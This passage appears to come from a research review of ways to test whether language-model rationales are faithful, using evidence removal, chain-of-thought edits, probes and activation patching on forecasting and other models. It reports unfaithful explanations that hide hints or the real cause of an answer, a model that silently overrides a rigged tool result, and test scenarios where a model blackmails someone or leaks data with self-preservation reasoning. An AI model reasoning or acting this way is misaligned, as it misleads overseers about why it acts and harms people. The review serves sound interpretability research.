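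A fairer comparison would use rationales written while the article was still in the prompt. One could count how often these rationales cited genuine articles and how often they cited misleading ones that moved the forecast by similar amounts.

### How much of the shift is noise

Repeated forecasts also vary by chance, and 0.05 is a small shift. Suppose the probabilities from single runs of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard error of

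$$0.04 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.033$$

The threshold of 0.05 is only about 1.5 standard errors. If the variation is normally distributed, about 13% of removals with no real effect would still exceed the threshold. If 950 of the 1,303 articles made no difference, around 120 of them would appear among the 460 "high-impact" pairs. In those cases, we would expect a faithful rationale to keep the same reasoning.

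The result is sensitive to the assumed variation. With a standard deviation of about 0.066, chance would push some 460 pairs over the threshold even if no article mattered. All the removals for one question are also compared with the same three original runs. If those runs give unusually high probabilities, every article for that question will seem to have mattered.

Variation on this scale is plausible for a small model. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a forecaster based on Qwen2.5-7B twice on the same questions with nothing changed. The two forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, even though each was the median of five samples. Their system also wrote its own search queries, which could have added to the variation, so the figure may not apply to Eternis-Forecaster.

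To guard against noise, Sarfati and colleagues averaged three runs, put the original prompts through the same process and built a baseline for changes in the text. They also said they would check that the probability shifts stood out from ordinary variation between runs, but they report no result. A simple way to do this is to split a larger set of original runs into groups of three and count how often the group averages differ by more than 0.05. If they averaged 30 runs of each prompt and the standard deviation was 0.04, the 0.05 threshold would be almost five standard errors, so there would be few false alarms.

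Noise probably makes the correlation of 0.22 too low, since random error in either measure tends to weaken a correlation. It probably also makes the 23% too high, because it makes some removals that had no effect look influential.

Another option is to ask a model directly whether a news item should move a forecast up, down or not at all. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) did this with small models in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, because they considered the difference between two noisy probability estimates "fragile". For an 8-billion-parameter model, agreement with the direction in which human forecasters had moved rose from 0.34 to nearly 0.49. This method is useful for testing whether a model understands the news, but less useful for testing faithfulness, because the answer is another statement by the model and would need checking against what the model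 does.

### What counts as changed reasoning

The measure of text similarity also has problems. Sarfati and colleagues averaged two scores, one based on shared words and the other on matching sequences of characters. The word score divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

Such scores have the same weakness as BLEU and ROUGE, which can be high when two texts share wording but differ in meaning. For example, "Falling inflation makes a cut likely" and "Falling inflation makes a cut unlikely" score 0.71, so a rationale could count as nearly unchanged even if its argument were reversed.

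This problem is worse for long texts. If a long text loses only the one sentence that cited the removed article, the change may be smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs. The 107 silent cases may therefore include some where the reasoning did change in response to the removal. Sarfati and colleagues also recorded whether each text cited the removed article by name or title, but they based the 23% on the similarity score.

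Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use a measure that depends less on exact wording. They study language models that judge summaries, changing the label on a summary but not its text. To see how much the judge's explanation changes, they convert each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure the distance between the lists. A paraphrase would count as similar, but so could an explanation in which "likely" had become "unlikely", since texts on the same subject usually get similar numbers. For forecasts, a more direct method would be to list the reasons in each rationale, note whether each one raises or lowers the probability, and compare the lists.

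### Articles that repeat one another

When two articles both report the fall in inflation, each can hide the other's effect on the forecast, just as a market price can hide the effect of the articles that support it. If the forecast is 0.70 with both articles, 0.69 with either one alone and 0.55 with neither, removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. A rationale that cites inflation would then wrongly fail the test.

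Duplicate evidence can also make a faithful rationale appear to omit an article's influence. If removing an article leaves only one report that inflation is falling, the model may become slightly less confident. The probability might then drop by 0.06 while the reasoning still correctly cites falling inflation. Under the 0.05 threshold, the removed article counts as influential even though the text doesn't reflect its removal.

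Sarfati and colleagues also ran each question with no articles, which shows the articles' combined effect, but their main results cover only removing one article at a time. Five articles can be kept or removed in only 32 combinations, so testing them all is practical for a small model. Grouping articles that report the same fact and removing each group together would take fewer runs. The same method works for a market price in the prompt if the articles also quote it.

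### What a rationale may leave out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests with hidden hints confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. They reason that if a model omits a hint only because it has to be selective, it should sometimes mention the hint in other attempts at the same question.

They took 128 samples for each question from three small models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 answers acknowledged it reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for two versions of Llama 3. When the hint was in the question's metadata or marked by black squares, sampling more answers did little to raise that chance. Selectivity may explain some of the failures to mention the professor's opinion, but it does not explain the failures to mention the other hints.

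A model could also reach a figure of about 0.9 while rarely mentioning the hint. If it mentioned the hint in only 13% of its answers, it would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts ($1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$), but someone reading a single rationale would see no mention of it 87% of the time.

Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation need not describe every internal step, but they require it to disclose all the critical causes. By that standard, brevity hardly excuses the omissions in the hint experiments, which count only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The case against Eternis-Forecaster is weaker because the 23% includes both small and large shifts. A shift of 0.06 from one of several articles may not deserve a sentence, but a shift of 0.30 almost certainly does. Reporting the omission rate separately for small and large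 shifts would show how much of it brevity could excuse.

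## Testing a rationale by removing or altering the reasoning

Removing an article can show that it influenced the forecast, but not whether it did so through the written reasoning. To test that, researchers leave the articles alone and change the reasoning. If the forecast stays the same whatever happens to the text, the model did not need the text to reach it. These tests apply only to a chain of thought, not to a post-hoc explanation. They also require researchers to be able to edit the model's output partway through, and most of the studies below used small open-weight models.

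### The interventions

Most of the tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Suppose the central bank model reasons that inflation has fallen, hiring is weak and an official urges patience, and then forecasts 0.70. A tester could change the reasoning in six ways:

| Intervention | What replaces the original reasoning |
|---|---|
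| Forced answering | Nothing, so the model must give its forecast at once |
| Truncation | Only the sentence about inflation, followed by a request for the forecast |
| Inserted error | "Inflation has risen for a third month," after which the model continues reasoning |
| Dropped step | The same text without the sentence about hiring |
| Filler | A row of dots |
| Paraphrase | The same reasons in other words |

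If the forecast depends on the reasoning, the first four changes should often alter it. Replacing the reasoning with filler tests whether the model benefits merely from the extra computation it does while producing text. A paraphrase should not change the forecast. If it does, the original wording may have carried information that a reader cannot see.

Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Answers to a set of logic questions depended on the reasoning more than answers to any other set except algebra, yet the reasoning raised accuracy there by just one percentage point, so a model can depend on reasoning that barely helps it. Replacing the reasoning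 with dots did not raise accuracy above answering without reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning.

Newer models also settle on an answer early for many questions. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut the reasoning of three Qwen3 models after every sentence and asked for an answer each time. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the answer changed on only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The 32% depends on the mix of tasks, since the answer changed on about half of the multiple-choice questions but almost never when the model had to pick a software tool. Answers often switched briefly and then switched back, about three times per question on multiple-choice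 and mathematics tasks, so a single cut can catch a temporary answer.

### Forced answering on a forecasting model

Sarfati and colleagues applied forced answering to Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger relative of the model in their evidence experiments. They followed the prompt with an empty reasoning section and the marker that opens the answer. The model answered each question ten times this way and ten times with its normal reasoning. The questions came from the OpenForesight test set, which supplied 302, and two sets based on Al Jazeera news.

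| Question set | Forced answer matches the usual answer | Rank correlation of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 56% | 0.78 |

The usual answer is the most common one across the ordinary runs. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the OpenForesight questions and by less on the other two sets.

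Average confidence was nearly identical with and without reasoning, even though the answers matched on only 67% of the test questions. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that stated confidence mostly tracks how hard a question is. Some of the differences in answers are probably due to chance, because in the smaller 8B model, even at the least random setting, only 66% of ordinary runs gave the most common answer. A useful baseline for the 67% would be how often two separate sets of ten ordinary runs share a most common answer.

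They also read the probabilities of the candidate answers directly from the model, before and after its reasoning. On 67% of questions, reasoning raised the probability of the answer the model had initially favored. When the forced answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 72% of the time and corrected it only 4% of the time. Most of the remaining cases ended in a different wrong answer. The correct answer was usually not among the candidates.

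To see where reasoning helps, Sarfati and colleagues measured how widely the initial probabilities $p_i$ were spread over the eight likeliest answers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

$H$ is 0 if one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. They divided the test questions into three equal groups:

| Initial spread | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy with reasoning |
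|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

The paper says that reasoning helps in the middle group and barely helps in the high group, but the gain is four percentage points in both. The three gains average about 3 points, not 1.9, so the exact benefit is uncertain, but it is small by either figure. A simple classifier that skipped the reasoning when the model seemed settled on an answer saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

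### What an early answer implies

The model usually has its answer available before it writes any reasons, but the reasons can still be right. Forced answering removes the reasoning but leaves the articles in the prompt, so the model can use them right away. If an article names Westminster Magistrates' Court, the forced answer will probably be that court. A rationale that cites the article is then correct about what caused the answer, even though the answer came first. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning produced after the conclusion can be faithful, although this is less likely. Such a rationale fails the strict standard in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, which requires the influence to pass through the reasoning, but it can still meet the basic causal definition.

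Combining forced answering with article removal would help to tell accurate reasons from invented ones when a model gives them after choosing its forecast. Suppose the central bank model, when forced to answer, gives 0.69 with the inflation article and 0.55 without it. A rationale that attributes the forecast to inflation is then correct about the early choice. If the forced forecast is 0.69 both times, and no other article reports the fall in inflation, the rationale is probably wrong about the cause.

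A matching answer also doesn't prove that the normal reasoning had no effect on the forecast. The model may be able to reach 0.70 either directly from the articles or by working through them in writing, and it may do the latter in an ordinary run.

Reasoning can also carry the influence of a hint without mentioning it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 exam questions on which a hint about a professor's supposed opinion swayed a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, pasted increasingly long portions of it into a prompt that contained no hint, and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the text, and the increase was usually gradual. A truncation test would show that the answer depended on this reasoning, but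 someone reading the reasoning would not learn that the professor's supposed opinion had influenced it.

### Task difficulty

Whether a model follows its written reasoning depends heavily on how hard the task is for it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The continuation could ignore the error, openly correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. This table gives the share that ended in a wrong answer:

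| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed errors more often where it was weaker. Changing a number misled it 3.9% of the time on school mathematics and 64.5% of the time on multi-step arithmetic. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit, but these are not shares of the total variation in the results. DeepSeek doesn't follow the pattern neatly, and its training for reasoning seems to have made it better at resisting errors.

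Scoring mistakes exaggerate the slope somewhat. In a random sample of BIG-Bench Hard continuations, two human annotators found that 24% had followed the error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The human figures were 15% for the exam questions and 0% for school mathematics, so the order stayed the same.

Forecasting questions don't fit this pattern well. Eternis-Forecaster 32B finds its test questions hard, getting about two-thirds of them wrong, yet it gains little from reasoning. This is probably because arithmetic is hard when it takes many steps, while a forecast is often hard because the prompt lacks the decisive fact, which more reasoning can't supply. The two experiments also measure different things. Sarfati and colleagues did not insert errors into the forecaster's reasoning, so a wrong step might still change its forecast, even though it seldom needs correct reasoning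 to reach one.

### Problems with edited reasoning

Many tests that insert errors into the reasoning may mainly detect where the answer appears. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to 300 school mathematics problems. Corrupting the last third of each solution cut accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first deleted only the closing line that stated the answer, the same corruption cut accuracy by 4 points. Models with about 7 billion parameters mostly repeated a wrong closing answer even when every earlier step was correct, but a 32-billion-parameter model did so only about 1% of the time.

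A forecasting rationale often ends with a sentence such as "I estimate 70%." If a tester changes the 70% to 30% and the model's forecast falls, this shows only that the model can copy a number. Garcia recommends checking how well the model does with the question alone, recording where the answer appears in the text, and placing errors throughout the text. Some of Jia and Mu's edits also stated a wrong answer outright, but their other edits misled Gemma about as often on the exam questions.

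An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have read the altered reasoning and corrected it. For example, the central bank model may find the sentence "Inflation has risen for a third month" in its reasoning, check the article, write that inflation has in fact fallen, and forecast 0.70 again. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that nine open-weight reasoning models usually recovered from wrong steps, invented facts and random characters. Phrases of doubt such as "let me check" helped them recover. Some disruptions made the reasoning more than 200% longer, which suggests that the models were not ignoring it.

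It is hard to tell whether a continuation corrected the error or ignored it. Jia and Mu used a language model as the judge. Among continuations that did not follow the error, the judge classed between 4% and 89% as ignoring it, depending on its instructions.

Paraphrasing has a similar complication, because a paraphrase can change the answer even when the original wording contains no secret code. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing lowered accuracy and shortened the reasoning, apparently because the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt and the models then checked their work less.

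Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write. Macar and colleagues tested this in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail somebody or leak private information. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into its reasoning. Sentences written by hand or copied from other reasoning had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely. A test with hand-written edits could therefore lead a tester to conclude wrongly that a model's reasoning doesn't affect what it does.

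Removing a single step usually understates its importance, because reasoning tends to repeat itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could often recover the correct answer from the remaining steps. A model may also write the missing idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the text until the idea no longer appeared, then measured the effect. Plans for blackmail kept reappearing, and eliminating them had a large effect. Statements about self-preservation, which a reader might easily have taken for the motive, disappeared after one to four attempts, and eliminating them had almost no effect.

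### Steps that look important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues tested more generally whether the important steps can be recognised from the text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), the importance of a step is how much it changes the chance that the model will reach its eventual answer:

$$\text{importance} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text up to and including the step}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text before the step})$$

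They estimated these chances by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point, and counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure it moved the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, a sentence suggesting an error in the set-up had no effect, but a similar sentence about the coordinates of one point raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

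Only about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, the main model in this test, were consequential. More responses to harder problem sets contained at least one such step, which agrees with Jia and Mu's finding on difficulty. Language models that read the reasoning and rated each step were poor at finding the consequential ones. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained to find consequential steps reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. The judges were all language models and the problems were mathematical, so human readers of forecasts might do better or worse.

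A step can score zero and still be necessary. If the central bank model almost always writes that inflation has fallen, the probability of its final forecast already reflects that sentence, and writing it barely changes that probability. The probability might still drop sharply if the sentence said the opposite. Du and colleagues note that a necessary step in a logic problem can likewise have zero importance by their measure.

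*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the earlier steps that each reasoning step logically needs with those that affect the model's predictions. The model tended to be less certain when its answer relied on more than the stated support. This reliance had only a weak or inconsistent link to whether the answer was correct, so a correct answer is little evidence that the model followed its written argument.

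### When writing reasons makes a prediction worse

Reasoning that influences a prediction can make it worse. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) studied models that predict whether a shopper will act, for example by using a coupon. A "scored" prediction is the probability the model gives to "yes" as the first word of its answer. A "generated" prediction is the same probability, measured after the model has written two to four sentences of reasons.

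They measured accuracy as the chance that a shopper who acted received a higher score than one who did not, so guessing would give 50%. Scored predictions did better in 12 of 13 comparisons, by up to 14.5 points. On grocery coupons, the largest drop was from 72.1% to 58.4%, for a model trained specifically to write rationales.

After that model wrote its reasons, 87% of its probabilities were below 0.02 or above 0.98. It also relied less on the strongest predictor, how often the shopper had redeemed coupons before. The rank correlation between past redemptions and the prediction fell from 0.72 to 0.31, and only 17% of the rationales mentioned past redemptions. Many gave a plausible explanation based on price sensitivity instead. In a separate test on online vouchers, an empty reasoning section did not reduce accuracy, so the content of the reasons seems to have lowered it.

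The extreme probabilities are the more visible fault, but they are a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. On another dataset, a model without special training put 68% of its predictions at the extremes and lost only 3.9 points. The loss was greater where the rationales neglected the strongest predictor, though this is a correlation across a few models and datasets.

Writing a rationale sometimes improved calibration while worsening the ranking. One model's Brier score on grocery coupons improved from 0.469 to 0.219 when it wrote a rationale first, and to 0.149 when it stated a probability before anything else. About 20% of these shoppers used the coupon, so forecasting 0.20 for every shopper would have scored 0.16, better than the forecasts that followed a rationale.

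The effect was small in GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, which lost 1.4 points when it wrote prose before its number. All the data came from retail. Kraisingkorn and colleagues recommend taking the scored prediction first and writing the explanation afterwards, which protects the ranking but makes every rationale post-hoc.

### When forecasting agents gain from reasoning

An agent that does its own research may need reasoning more than Eternis-Forecaster does, because it has to decide what to look for, while Eternis-Forecaster is given its articles. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026. An ordinary search agent did markedly worse at low effort, while AuditForecast, which follows a fixed procedure, remained fairly stable. Low effort may have hurt the search agent's research as well as its judgement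 of the evidence.

In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Louis Wang (2026) compared several methods on ForecastBench questions. One estimated a probability from how often a data series had risen over similar periods in the past. Another imitated a team of forecasting agents. A third, called a router, chose between methods based on features such as the amount of past data and whether there was a market price. Over 16 sets of questions, the router had an average Brier score of 0.1839, compared with 0.1841 for the method using past data alone.

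The best method depended on the source of the question. On one set from October 2025, forecasts from past data scored better than the imitation team on armed conflict (0.111 against 0.154, where lower is better) but worse on Polymarket questions (0.021 against 0.017). The results suggest that different questions call for different evidence, but they can't show how much a language model gains by writing out its reasoning, because the "agents" in these tests were fixed formulas standing in for language models.

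## Checking a rationale against the model's internal activations

Anyone with a copy of a model can also record the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and writing a forecast. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation, for every token. Eternis-Forecaster 8B has 36 layers and its prompts average about 2,900 tokens, so it computes more than 100,000 activations before it writes any reasoning. Nobody can interpret these lists just by reading them, but researchers have several ways to extract information from them.

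### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the forecaster's final answer would be correct. The training data were the forecaster's answers to past questions, which a language model had marked right or wrong.

A probe first has to reduce thousands of activations to an input of fixed size, a step called pooling. The simplest way is to average them. If $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the activations of $N$ tokens at one layer, a mean-pooled linear probe estimates the chance that the answer is correct as

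$$\hat{p} = \sigma\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat{p}$ is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and the probe learns how much weight to give each token. Covariance pooling measures how strongly different patterns in the activations occur together across the text, which an average can't capture.

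Sarfati and colleagues tried all three methods at every layer and at seven points from the start of the reasoning to its end, and chose a covariance probe at layer 21, applied late in the reasoning. They appear to have compared the options on the same 302 questions on which they report the probe's results, which would make it look slightly better than it is.

### Calibration on three models

To measure calibration, they grouped answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

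$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. They also tested probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. "Ranking" in the table is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Probe | Calibration error: probe | Calibration error: stated | Ranking: probe | Ranking: stated |
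|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | covariance, layer 21 | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | mean, layer 28 | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | attention, layer 18 | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

For the Eternis forecaster, the probe has half the calibration error of the forecaster's stated confidence but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The forecaster is overconfident mainly when its stated confidence is above 0.5. Answers it puts at 0.93 are right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would correct much of this without access to activations. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues adjusted stated confidence in a similar way. For a model trained to be well calibrated, the adjusted confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against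 0.143), although the probe ranked answers better.

The probes also improved the ranking on the GLM models. However, GLM-4.7-Flash often drafts its answer during its reasoning, which gives the probe a direct clue. On the 423 usable runs without such a draft, the probe's ranking advantage was 0.055, small enough to be due to chance. GLM-4.5-Air's probe still had an advantage of 0.110 on runs that did not state a probability early.

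A probe on the Eternis forecaster that uses only activations from the prompt, before any reasoning, ranks answers about as well as the probe in the table. It gives the same estimate for all ten runs of a question, so the estimate must depend on the question and its articles, not on what the model writes about them.

### The "lie detector"

Sarfati and colleagues then used a different probe, with attention pooling at layer 20, in their evidence experiments, where they had removed an article or added a misleading one. The paper calls this probe a "lie detector". Over 1,792 altered prompts, the size of the change in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of about 0.57 with the size of the change in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, the directions matched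 79% of the time.

That name is too strong, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whereas these rationales leave out an influence. When an article is removed, the model also has no indication that it is missing. An unmentioned influence can even work through the written reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava also found with hints.

The probe was trained only on whether answers were correct, so it also learned nothing about honesty or reasons. Suppose removing the inflation article lowers the central bank forecast from 0.70 to 0.60 and the probe's estimate from 0.68 to 0.61. The tester can attribute these drops to the article only because the tester removed it. For the original forecast alone, the probe would return 0.68, which doesn't show whether it was based on inflation, hiring or the market price.

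Some of the agreement between probe and forecast may be chance. If the model happens to reason more confidently in one run, that could raise both the probe's reading and the forecast, whatever the article contributed. And if removals lowered each figure 70% of the time, independently of the other, the two would still move in the same direction in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). Sarfati and colleagues contrast the correlation of 0.57 with the 0.22 they found for changes in the reasoning text, but the 0.57 includes the misleading articles as well as the removals, and the 0.22 covers only removals.

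Sarfati and colleagues matched each silent case with one where the forecast had shifted by nearly the same amount and the reasoning had changed too. The probe's estimate shifted by an average of 0.065 in the silent cases and 0.088 in the others, and they conclude that the model "genuinely processes the two differently". They may be right, but some silent cases are probably false alarms caused by noise, and the probe's estimate should shift little in those. The probe's input also includes activations from the reasoning text, so its estimate should shift less when that text stays much the same. Running the probe on repeated runs of an unchanged prompt would show how much of the 0.065 is ordinary variation.

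### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching comes closer to identifying a reason, because it traces how a particular part of the prompt affects the output. In an invented example, a tester runs the central bank model three times:

1. With the original prompt, which says that inflation has "fallen", the forecast is 0.70.
2. With "risen" in place of "fallen", it is 0.50.
3. With "risen" still in the prompt, the tester replaces the activation at that word, at one layer, with the activation from the first run. The forecast is now 0.62.

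The copied activation restores 0.12 of the 0.20 difference, so it carries much of the word's influence. Repeating the third run for other tokens and layers shows where the influence passes through the model.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used such maps to test post-hoc explanations. They made one map for the model's answer and one for its explanation, then scored how similar the two were, from −1 to 1. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of three reasoning datasets. The chat versions scored between 0.11 and 0.51, generally higher than the versions without chat training.

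A high score means that the same parts of the prompt influenced the answer and the explanation, but the explanation may not mention them. For example, if the market price strongly influenced both the central bank forecast and a paragraph about inflation, the score could be high even though the paragraph never mentions the price.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because a full map needs one run per activation, or up to about 100,000 runs for a prompt as long as Eternis-Forecaster's. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to predict the results of patching, which might avoid some of these runs, and reports that Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of its own results. Yeo and colleagues' method also requires the replacement to have as many tokens as the original, so a tester can swap one word for another but can't simply delete an article from the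 prompt.

Patching can also test whether an answer depends on the chain of thought. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. As a control, it does the same at random tokens outside the reasoning, since replacing any activations might disturb the model.

Such measures sometimes rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tested several of them on exam questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. Blocking the answer's access to the reasoning should therefore have affected Qwen3-8B more than the DeepSeek model, but it affected Qwen3-8B less. Measures based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer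 is to small changes at each token, ranked the two models in the expected order. With only two models, though, a random ranking would be right half the time.

Copying activations into a model can change its output for reasons unrelated to the information they carry. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This made them give that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but only 0.4% to 6.4% of their later explanations attributed it to the expert. To test whether the explanations drew on the expert's opinion without mentioning it, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering run into the explaining run. This shifted the model's predictions for the explanation by 0.194 on the paper's scale. Activations from a run where the expert had named a different option shifted them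 by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting outside activations, whatever they contained.

The same experiments show the limits of probes. Eftekharizadeh could recover the expert's choice very accurately from the activations, but erasing the pattern that encoded it had no measurable effect on Qwen3-1.7B's explanations. In the model where erasure had the largest effect, erasing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments don't show that these models' explanations use the expert's opinion, though they may. The correctness signal in Eternis-Forecaster may likewise play no part in its forecasts, since a probe can extract information that the model doesn't use.

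### Putting activations into words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models in which the first describes an activation in English and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

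In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model confirmed that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result. A forecaster could likewise settle on 0.70 early and then write as though its search results had produced the number.

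The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that are not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for general themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check important findings by other means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without explaining what the activation does. For example, "An interest rate decision with a market price of 0.68" might identify an activation in the central bank model even if the price had no effect on the forecast.

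One can test a description causally by editing it and inserting the resulting change into the model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the model's poem changed to match about half the time. With a forecasting model, one could edit the market price in the description and see whether the forecast changed.

It might also help to describe how a model's activations differ between a prompt with the inflation article and one without it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on word analogies, using sums such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word. They also used differences between models to recover secret words that a model was fine-tuned to conceal,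 but they did not test forecasts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) instead trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations, so a tester could ask directly about a market price.

### Comparing the computation with the reasoning

Some systems use activations to classify whole reasoning texts as faithful or unfaithful. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced CIE-Scorer, which picks the most informative tokens in each sentence and traces the internal features that contributed to them, producing a network of influences for each sentence. It then compares the relations among these networks with the relations among the sentences' ordinary activations, and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets.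 A mismatch does not identify which reason is missing or invented, because the score compares two sets of numbers and does not check the content of the sentences.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method whose output is closer to readable reasons. VERITAS translates the activations at each layer into words that those activations make the model more likely to write later. It then compares pairs of faithful and unfaithful texts about the same question to find which words distinguish them. For instance, "text", "provided" and "assess" were more prominent in the activations for faithful reasoning. A simple classifier predicts whether a text is faithful from the strength of these words and how that strength changes across the layers and the text.

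Averaged over five datasets, VERITAS had a balanced accuracy of 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 0.5. The strongest alternatives scored 0.655 and 0.644.

Most of the reasoning came from other models, however, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. VERITAS fed the finished texts into Qwen and Llama and recorded the activations, so it had no access to the computation that produced most of them. It was probably detecting signs of unfaithfulness in the wording. It scored highest on BonaFide, a dataset in which a text that follows a misleading hint counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. A careful reader can check this without activations. The language-model judges that VERITAS beat had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might do much better.

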